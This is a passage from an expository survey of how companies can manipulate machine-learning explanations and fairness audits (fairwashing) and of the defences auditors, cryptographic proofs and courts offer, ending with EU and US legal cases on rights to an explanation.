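The same formula shows how a surrogate could evade FRAUD-Detect. Suppose a model refuses 72 of 900 majority applicants and 28 of 100 minority applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves half of the refused applicants in each group has a gap of 10 points and 95 percent fidelity. Because $t=1$ and $f=0.5$ in both groups, the divergence is zero and FRAUD-Detect would find nothing. Plain fidelity would still differ between the groups, at 96 percent for the majority and 86 percent for the minority.

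### How well the group comparison worked

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income and a bank marketing dataset, with four kinds of black box and two kinds of surrogate. The divergence grew as they forced the surrogates to look fairer. For example, when they halved the apparent gap of decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, the divergence quadrupled.

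A deployer who knows about the test could search for the fairest-looking surrogate that passes it. For one black box on COMPAS with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 would let the deployer present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the surrogate's gap would be at least 0.107, so the deployer could still hide half of the bias.

Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the test as robust to such a deployer, but that depends on choosing the right threshold, which varies with the dataset and the black box. The auditor could estimate the threshold by fitting her own unmanipulated surrogates to the black box's decisions and measuring how uneven their errors are. She could then compare the deployer's surrogate with hers.

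### What queries alone can reveal

Each of these defences needs realistic cases as well as query access. An auditor who has both has a good chance of exposing a crude scaffolded classifier, or a surrogate that misreports many decisions about one group. She can't expect to catch a surrogate whose errors look ordinary, or a deployer who reports the most convenient of several true explanations.

The deployer must not choose the auditor's data. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) left the model intact and manipulated the background sample that SHAP uses. Without being detected, they made a sensitive feature look less important in explanations of the difference between groups. An auditor who draws her own background sample avoids this particular manipulation.

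Even good data won't help an auditor if the deployer gives her access to a different model from the one it uses on the public. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, study companies that must open a special interface for auditors. They prove that if this interface is the auditor's only source, she can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The company can serve a fair model there and an unfair one everywhere else. Asking how the model treats each race, as six of the law students did, would only get her an accurate description of the fair model.

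Detection then requires a second source that the company doesn't control, such as decisions from its public website. The two sources may not match perfectly. In an experiment on the Adult Income dataset, for example, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues inferred gender from names with 94.2 percent accuracy. The auditor therefore checks whether the sources disagree more often than such errors would explain.

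An honest company should produce about 7 mismatches in 127 cross-checks. The paper's formula gives about 19 for a company that changed a tenth of the answers. In the experiment, the auditor detected manipulation 70 percent of the time when 127 of her 750 queries were cross-checks. She must get the expected match rate of 94.2 percent from an independent source, because a company that could understate it could pass off its manipulation as noise.

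## Checks that do not rely on the explanation

Slack and colleagues hid biased models from LIME and SHAP. An outcome test, which compares a model's decisions across groups without using an explanation, would have exposed these models at once because their demographic parity ratio was zero. An auditor who can run such a test may not seem to need explanations.

### Eight defendants and three rules

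Suppose an auditor has the records of eight defendants and the decisions of three bail models. The race rule releases only white defendants. The arrests rule releases anyone with no prior arrests. The double standard releases any white defendant who has a job, but releases a Black defendant only if he has a job and no prior arrests.

| Defendant | Race | Prior arrests | Job | Race rule | Arrests rule | Double standard |
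|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black | Yes | Yes | Detain | Detain | Detain |
| B | Black | Yes | Yes | Detain | Detain | Detain |
| C | Black | Yes | No | Detain | Detain | Detain |
| D | Black | No | Yes | Detain | Release | Release |
| E | White | No | Yes | Release | Release | Release |
| F | White | No | Yes | Release | Release | Release |
| G | White | No | No | Release | Release | Detain |
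| H | White | Yes | Yes | Release | Detain | Release |

The race rule releases none of the four Black defendants and all four white ones, so the ratio of the release rates is 0 and the gap is 100 percentage points. The double standard and the arrests rule each release one Black defendant and three white ones, for a ratio of 0.33 and a gap of 50 points. The outcome test therefore gives the same result for both, although only the double standard uses race. Defendants A and H both have a job and prior arrests. The double standard releases H, who is white, and detains A, while the arrests rule detains both. An auditor could look for matched pairs like this one, but few people match exactly in a dataset with dozens of features.

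The test also can't show whether a gap is justified. For the arrests rule, that depends on whether arrests predict missed court dates and whether the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, and the table has no information about either. Laberge and colleagues give the example of decisions based on physical strength, which correlate with gender even if the model never uses gender.

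They also describe how an explanation can come back into such a dispute. An auditor asks for the model's outputs by group and finds a gap. The company replies that the model doesn't use the sensitive feature and that acceptable features account for the difference. To check this, the auditor calculates SHAP attributions for the people in one group, using the other group as the background sample, and averages them. If $\Phi_i$ is the average attribution of feature $i$, then

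$$\sum_i \Phi_i=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid s=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid s=1],$$

so the attributions divide the gap among the features. For the arrests rule in the table, arrests account for all 50 points and race for none. For the double standard, race accounts for 37.5 points and arrests for 15.6, while having a job offsets 3.1. An honest calculation therefore separates two models that the outcome test could not. A deployer whose model has a moderate gap and a plausible excuse still has a reason to manipulate the explanation.

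### When the deployer supplies the data

An outcome test needs a set of decisions, which the company often provides. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied an audit with three parties. A company gives an auditor a sample of its data. The auditor checks whether the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable decisions is at least 0.8, as required. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full dataset to check whether the sample was representative.

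Lafargue and colleagues recommend that the authority combine several statistical tests, because each one picks up different kinds of tampering:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, here the distributions of decisions within each group.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far the records in one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other.
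- The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the frequencies of different kinds of record differ.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares the datasets through the average similarity of their records.

For all but the first, the authority draws many honest samples from the full data, each the same size as the company's sample. It rejects the company's sample if that sample is further from the full data than 95 percent of the honest ones.

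The researchers trained neural networks on seven datasets and then acted as a dishonest company that knows the tests. The table shows the highest ratio they reached with a sample that passed all seven versions of the tests.

| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
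| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The tests stopped the company from reaching 0.8 on four datasets. On two of the others, the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8, so a small distortion was enough to reach it. The fraud data were vulnerable because only about 1 percent of the cases have the positive outcome. A sample of 2,000 contains about 20 such cases, so a few changes can greatly alter the ratio. Samples with invented or altered personal details were easy to detect.

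Larger samples helped the authority most, so Lafargue and colleagues recommend them, along with combined tests and access to the full dataset. They also advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely. However, combining tests raises the risk of false alarms. If an honest sample has a 5 percent chance of failing each of seven independent tests, it has a 30 percent chance of failing at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but the authority would need to set its threshold for the whole set of tests to avoid accusing honest companies.

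An authority that holds the full dataset, including the decisions, can also calculate the true ratio itself. The tests are then useful mainly for showing that the company misled the auditor, which is a separate offence in this setting.

Laberge and colleagues biased SHAP's background sample, and other researchers have compromised different inputs. In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) tampered with the model's output scores in a way that exact Shapley values cannot detect, although practical SHAP programs detected it to varying degrees. In *The Unseen Hand*, a small study of 520 patients and 1,000 loan applicants, Khan and Khan (2026) corrupted the record of which person each score belonged to. This could shift fairness measures as well as SHAP values, but most of their settings widened the gap in the loan data.

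### Data the auditor collects herself

An auditor can avoid these problems by collecting the decisions herself, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a bank approves 70 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, the auditor needs about 350 people in each group. If she samples at random and a tenth of the applicants are Black, she needs about 2,100 decisions in all. People who complain are easier to find, but their refusal rate will be unusually high.

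A few independent records can still help her check the answers the company gives. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few answers a dishonest company has to change. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by one over the size of the group, so hiding part of a gap takes at least

$$(\text{true gap}-\text{permitted gap})\times\text{size of the smaller group}$$

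changes. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, the company can hide one percentage point by changing two answers. If the smaller group has only 40 people, four changes can hide ten points.

The auditor can mix in some cases whose real answers she already knows. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognise a known case with probability $q$, then $k$ known cases expose it with probability

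$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive feature, the company had to change 39 of 1,389 answers to hide half of a 16-point gap. With $q=0.8$, checking five known cases would catch the manipulation 11 percent of the time, and checking 50 would catch it 68 percent.

### Hiding the auditor's queries

A company that can see which cases an auditor asks about can treat those cases differently. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic screening.

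Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide the auditor's queries from the company. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases, and the company records its model's decision on each. The auditor then retrieves the decisions for a smaller sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one. The company can't change its recorded answers after the audit begins. It doesn't have to alter its model, and each lookup takes about a tenth of a second for a database of one gibibyte (about a billion bytes).

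In the COMPAS example, the pool held 2,778 cases. The researchers calculated that the company would now have to change 156 answers, and that checking 50 known cases would catch it 90 percent of the time instead of 68. The method helped much less on a dataset of Twitter posts in which the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the pool, raising the chance of detection from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. The risk of detection depends on the share of answers the company changes, and a pool twice as large needs twice as many changes for the same effect. Changing 78 of 2,778 answers, the same share as 39 of 1,389, would hide half the gap in the pool. The figure of 156 comes from assuming that the company removes the whole gap to protect itself against an unlucky sample. A company that accepted roughly even odds of passing could stop at 78 and run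 no more risk of detection than before. The theorem behind the method shows how many changes are enough to pass reliably, but it does not show that a company making fewer would fail.

Hiding the queries would still have prevented the tactic Reuters described, because the regulators' searches would have been secret. But the company knows the pool, so it can answer fairly for everyone in it and keep treating everyone else unfairly. Godinot and colleagues therefore want the pool to represent the people the model is used to judge.

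### After the audit

A company can change its model after passing an audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model could be if the company only had to keep the answers the auditor had inspected.

Suppose there are two groups of 500 applicants, and the audited model approves 300 people in the first and 250 in the second, a gap of 10 points. The company could widen the gap by approving the 200 people it refused in the first group and refusing the 250 it approved in the second, which makes 450 possible changes. If the auditor inspects 100 of those cases, 350 remain. Each moves the gap by one 500th, so the gap can rise by 70 points, to 80. In general, if the company could make $N$ such changes, the auditor inspects $B$ cases and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, the possible increase is at least

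$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

as long as $N$ exceeds $B$. This holds even if the auditor chooses the best cases to inspect.

That is a worst case, since few companies would reverse every uninspected decision that could widen the gap. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks produced smaller increases than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the increase but did not eliminate it. An auditor can test the model again while it is in use, or make the company commit in advance to one model.

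### Access to weights, code and training records

An auditor who has a copy of the model's weights can run the model on her own computer, where the company cannot see her queries or change the answers. She may find a scaffold's separate detector in the code. Training records can reveal manipulation that adds no separate part to the model, such as the gradient penalty that Dimanov and colleagues used.

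This access requires the company to hand over trade secrets and perhaps personal data, and the auditor needs people who can make sense of them. Inspecting a neural network's weights doesn't reveal which features matter, so the auditor still has to design tests. Lafargue and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider full access to a model's internals often unrealistic.

The auditor also has to check that the company has given her the right material. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed data they had promised, supplied data with errors that undermined published research, or gave researchers data that didn't match what users saw. An accidental error could spoil an audit as easily as deliberate deception. Running the copy on cases with known decisions would catch some of these problems.

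### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can let an outsider check some claims about a model without seeing it. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system for a bank that has to explain its loan decisions but wants to keep its model secret. The system combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a short string calculated from the model's weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later substitute different weights that fit the same string. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data.

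The system works as follows.

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, is public.
2. An applicant submits her details and a random number.
3. The bank combines her number with one it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate the altered copies that LIME needs. Neither side can choose the copies.
4. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
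5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

If the check succeeds, the applicant knows that the decision and the explanation came from the same committed model, and that the bank ran the stated version of LIME correctly. The bank can't rerun LIME in private until it gets a convenient result, but it could still choose convenient settings before committing to them.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues took some shortcuts. For example, the bank supplies a linear model and proves that no other could be much better, which takes less work than repeating the search for the best one inside the proof.

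They tested the system on three datasets with between 14 and 23 features. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost 5 minutes. At 1.5 minutes per proof, a bank with 10,000 applications a day would need about ten such servers running around the clock.

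The models were tiny by current standards. Each network had two layers of 16 units, each random forest had five or six trees, and each explanation used 300 altered copies. Rounding the networks' weights to make the proofs possible also reduced their accuracy by about 1 percent. The experiments therefore don't show that the method is computationally feasible for a large model.

More importantly, a valid proof doesn't mean the model is fair. If the bank commits to a scaffolded classifier, LIME will still give an innocent explanation, and the proof will correctly confirm that LIME produced it. A public architecture might reveal the scaffold's detector, but it wouldn't reveal that a single network had been trained to give innocent explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this kind of manipulation and suggest adding a cryptographic proof of how the bank trained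 the model. Someone would still have to examine the training method and data for bias.

Similar proofs exist for fairness scores. A company could prove that its committed model has a parity gap of 3 points on a particular dataset, but if the company chose the dataset, the sample could still be misleading even though the calculation is correct. Godinot and colleagues describe a system by Franzese and colleagues that instead checks fairness on the data a model receives in use. They also note that cryptographic methods like this usually need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware is another option, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

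## Whether explanations can serve as evidence in law and audits

A cryptographic proof can confirm that an explanation came from the model a bank committed to, but that model may still discriminate. Courts and auditors therefore have to decide how much weight to give an explanation supplied by the party under suspicion. Bordt and colleagues think it deserves very little. They argue that many explanations fit any one decision, that the supplier chooses among them, and that the recipient can't check the choice.

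How an explanation is chosen affects what an auditor can infer from it. Suppose half the models she sees use race, and a randomly chosen explanation omits race 90 percent of the time when the model ignores race and 10 percent of the time when the model uses it. If she picks one explanation at random and it omits race, there is a 90 percent chance that the model ignores race.

Now let the supplier generate 20 explanations and submit one that leaves race out. If each has a chance $q$ of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

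$$1-(1-q)^{20}.$$

That probability is 88 percent for a model that uses race and almost 100 percent for one that doesn't. The auditor's confidence that the model ignores race should therefore rise only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, and 20 explanations of one model wouldn't really be independent, so a real supplier would have less room to choose a favorable one.

An interested party's explanation can be strong evidence against that party even if it is weak evidence in its favour. If a supplier has 20 chances to produce an explanation that doesn't mention race and still submits one that does, the auditor should take the mention seriously, because a supplier whose model ignored race could almost always avoid it.

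### How far the argument holds

There is good evidence that many explanations can fit one decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit data. Goethals and colleagues describe a refused Australian applicant for whom one algorithm changed only the bank account and another changed only the applicant's other investments. Both explanations are as short as possible, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which to report.

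An explanation also depends on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

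Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This seems right about dividing credit among features, where LIME and SHAP measure slightly different things. But some questions have one answer, such as whether the model would have given a refused woman the loan if her record had said "male", and anyone who can query the model can find out. The ambiguity gives a deployer much more protection when it reports a chart of feature weights than when it has to answer that question.

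A regulator could also limit the supplier's choices by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data. Goethals and colleagues point out that a supplier that switches methods from case to case may attract attention, because a bar chart looks different from a counterfactual. A change of settings is less conspicuous, so fixing the settings in advance would help. The supplier would still choose the model, however, and an examiner will struggle to argue against an unusual design that predicts well, even if it happens to produce explanations that suit the supplier.

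The claim that recipients can't check the choice is truer of some recipients than others. Bordt and colleagues compare algorithms with human experts, whom people learn to trust by testing their judgments over many years. A loan applicant sees only one decision and one explanation, so the bank loses little by misleading her. A regulator who deals with the same bank every year is in a stronger position, provided she sometimes checks what it tells her.

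Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the supplied explanation and test the model's decisions directly on her own dataset. If she also has the code and training data, she can check that the company ran its explanation method properly, but not that the result is the correct explanation, because they think no such thing exists. The advice to ignore the explanation goes a little too far, because comparing it with the model can reveal that the company made a false statement, which may matter in court even if the model is fair.

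They also accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and runs the tests herself. The SHAP calculation that separated the double standard from the arrests rule is a test of this kind. They therefore object mainly to letting the deployer control the explanation.

### What one explanation reveals about a model

Günther and colleagues ask how much a person learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction, a problem that remains even when the supplier is honest.

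Start with all the models that the black box could be, for example all decision trees. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be those that make the same prediction about this person, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be those that also have the same explanation. If the explanation rules out at least one model, Günther and colleagues call it non-trivial. To be informative, it has to do more, and leave a less complex set of models:

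$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random noise. If we draw $n$ people and label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, the complexity is the average quality of the fit achieved by the best-fitting model in the set. It is high for a set that can fit almost any labels and zero for a set with only one model.

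For a linear model, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole formula, so the gradient is informative. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, because the output is flat between splits. A zero gradient for one applicant rules out only the trees that split exactly at her values. The explanation is therefore non-trivial, but it isn't informative, because the remaining trees can behave in almost any way.

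The paper proves a series of results like this for different explanation methods:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| A counterfactual | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
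| A counterfactual with proof that no smaller change works | | Even a tree of any depth |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP queries the model far from the case it explains. The proof uses the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with her. If every feature is continuous, almost nobody else in a sample shares an exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each person who doesn't in a tiny region of their own and give them any decision without changing her SHAP values.

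Data about people often consist of yes-or-no features that many people share. Such data resemble a grid with two cells along each feature, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative on a known grid. But with 37 features, that guarantee holds only when $n$ is at least about 137 billion. An explanation can therefore meet their definition of informative and still have no practical use. They acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

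The definition can also miss important information. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her if she were a man and nothing else had changed. This explanation rules out every model that ignores gender. Yet if the model could be any decision tree, the explanation is uninformative by this definition, because the remaining trees can still treat everybody else in any way. Günther and colleagues go too far when they say that one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. One incriminating explanation can still prove that a model is unfair, even though the theorem gives a good reason not to infer that a model is fair from one innocent explanation.

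One proposed remedy is for the developer to disclose more, such as a limit on the decision tree's depth or a guarantee that the explanation also holds for similar applicants. This works between colleagues, but when a company is under investigation, investigators need to check the extra disclosure as much as the explanation itself.

### Using a readable model instead

Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A readable model is its own explanation, so the deployer cannot choose among rival ones. Readers also react to the rules they see, as the law students did when they rejected the bail model. Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for anyone unwilling to leave the deployer any discretion.

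Readable models can still discriminate through proxies, as Massachusetts alleged of an early scorecard used by the student-loan company Earnest. People can see which inputs a readable model uses, but they still need to test its outcomes.

For a readable model to serve as evidence, the company also has to let people read it and use the same model on the public. Zhong and colleagues designed explanations for companies that want to keep a readable model secret, but these bring back the problem of selection. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well readable models work when the parties have opposing interests.

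The usual objection to Rudin's proposal is a loss of accuracy. Goethals and colleagues note that companies use black boxes on complex data because they predict better, and Bordt and colleagues warn that a ban could hold back innovation. For a lender with 20 columns of data, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence of that advantage. The lender could fit a readable model to the same data and report how many more defaults would result. If the difference is small, the lender would lose little by adopting Rudin's proposal, which would remove an opportunity for deception.

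### Explanations as leads

Developers can use an explanation without treating it as proof, because they can test what it suggests. When LIME showed that a text classifier relied on words from message headers, its developer could delete the headers, retrain the model and see what happened. A false lead would have wasted an afternoon. An auditor invited by the company and given full access can work the same way. Even disagreement between explanations can help, since each may suggest something different to test.

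Explanations can mislead even honest users. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data, reaching 96 percent accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A developer who looked only at the explanations might not notice that her model had learned nothing, although a simple accuracy test would reveal this. Explanations also can't identify a cause that isn't in the data. If smoking causes a disease but the records contain only age and blood pressure, an explanation may attribute the disease to age.

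Explanations produced in a cooperative setting can also be used later in an adversarial one. For example, a bank may produce explanations while debugging its model and later offer them to a court as proof that the model is fair. The bank then has a reason to show only some of the explanations, and the court can't repeat the tests that made them useful for debugging.

### Explanations for contesting a decision

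An explanation may help someone challenge a decision even if it proves nothing about fairness. If a bank says it refused a woman because of her low income, she can check whether it has her income right, object that income shouldn't count so heavily, or ask a person to review her case. A refusal without a reason gives her none of these options. Bordt and colleagues cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who argue that counterfactuals can help people understand, contest and alter decisions.

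One objection to relying on explanations is that the bank chooses which grounds an applicant can contest. If it cites her income and leaves out her gender, she will argue about her income. Bordt and colleagues add that a company can devise a false explanation to make its decision impossible to contest. They also quote Edwards and Veale's warning that a legal right to an explanation could encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply while the people affected gain nothing.

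How useful an explanation is for contesting a decision depends on the grounds for contesting it. Applicants can often use an explanation to spot a wrong entry in their record, because they know the right one. It does little to help them detect discrimination, which they could usually see only by comparing themselves with other applicants.

### The Austrian credit case

European law relies heavily on people being able to contest decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues considered it unsettled whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

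A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK in the judgment, a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city authority in charge of enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligations. CK appealed to an administrative court in Vienna.

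According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the firm's actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information was incorrect. It worried that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information that nobody could check, and it asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

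EU law fairly clearly requires an explanation to be true of the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union says the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A surrogate that matches 98 percent of a model's decisions but uses different features would seem to fail that standard, though the case didn't involve one. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, so the company has to simplify.

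The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) mentions that a suitable explanation could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual and could help CK correct or contest her score, but the firm would still choose which differences to mention.

It is harder to decide who can verify the explanation. The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the data behind those values, such as her date of birth, address and sex. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The list would have let her see whether the rule really produced those scores, but it would also have exposed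 other people's data.

Before the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) wrote in a non-binding opinion that the person must be able to verify that the information is accurate, and that the method and criteria are consistent with the result and caused it. He did not think this required disclosing the algorithm, which most people couldn't understand. But with only a plain description, CK could hardly confirm what caused her score, and could notice only a contradiction as blatant as the one in her case.

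The Court's procedure for disputed material gives public bodies a larger role. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court could also compare the material with what the company told the customer and, if it has the means, query the model, which would be a much better check than CK could carry out herself.

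### Other duties to explain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues say that lawyers are still debating how to interpret such provisions, but that a developer clearly can't just invent an explanation. They find it hard to imagine that LIME, SHAP and similar methods in their current form would be appropriate under the Act. Courts may be less demanding, since the Court of Justice was willing to suggest something like a counterfactual under the GDPR. Günther and colleagues find a single counterfactual uninformative about complex models.

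The draft that Bordt and colleagues examined in 2022 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their "users" to interpret the output. "Users" meant the organisations that deploy the systems, not the people the systems are used to assess, so a bank could satisfy this duty without telling a refused applicant anything. Bordt and colleagues thought the draft did not go as far as requiring explanations in the computer scientist's sense.

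The Earnest case shows the limits of the American duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who received the wrong reason couldn't tell from her letter that it was wrong. Finding the problem required comparing the company's list of possible reasons with the variables it used, which a state attorney general can do but an applicant can't.

### Wrong explanations outside the laboratory

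In the Earnest and Dun & Bradstreet cases, companies may have given people wrong information about automated decisions, but neither case establishes deliberate manipulation. Earnest denied the allegations, and the Vienna court remarked on contradictory information without finding that Dun & Bradstreet had set out to deceive CK. Neither case involves a tuned surrogate or a scaffolded classifier.

Goethals and colleagues describe plausible motives for manipulation, such as avoiding liability and increasing profits, but their scenarios are hypothetical. They wrote in 2023 that researchers should study the problem before companies widely adopted explanation methods.

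Court records may be a poor guide to how often dishonest suppliers select misleading explanations, because the selected explanations can all be technically correct and so leave little trace. CK had grounds for complaint because the firm's explanation contradicted how it had treated her. If the firm had given her a true but minor reason for the refusal, she would have had no such contradiction to point to.
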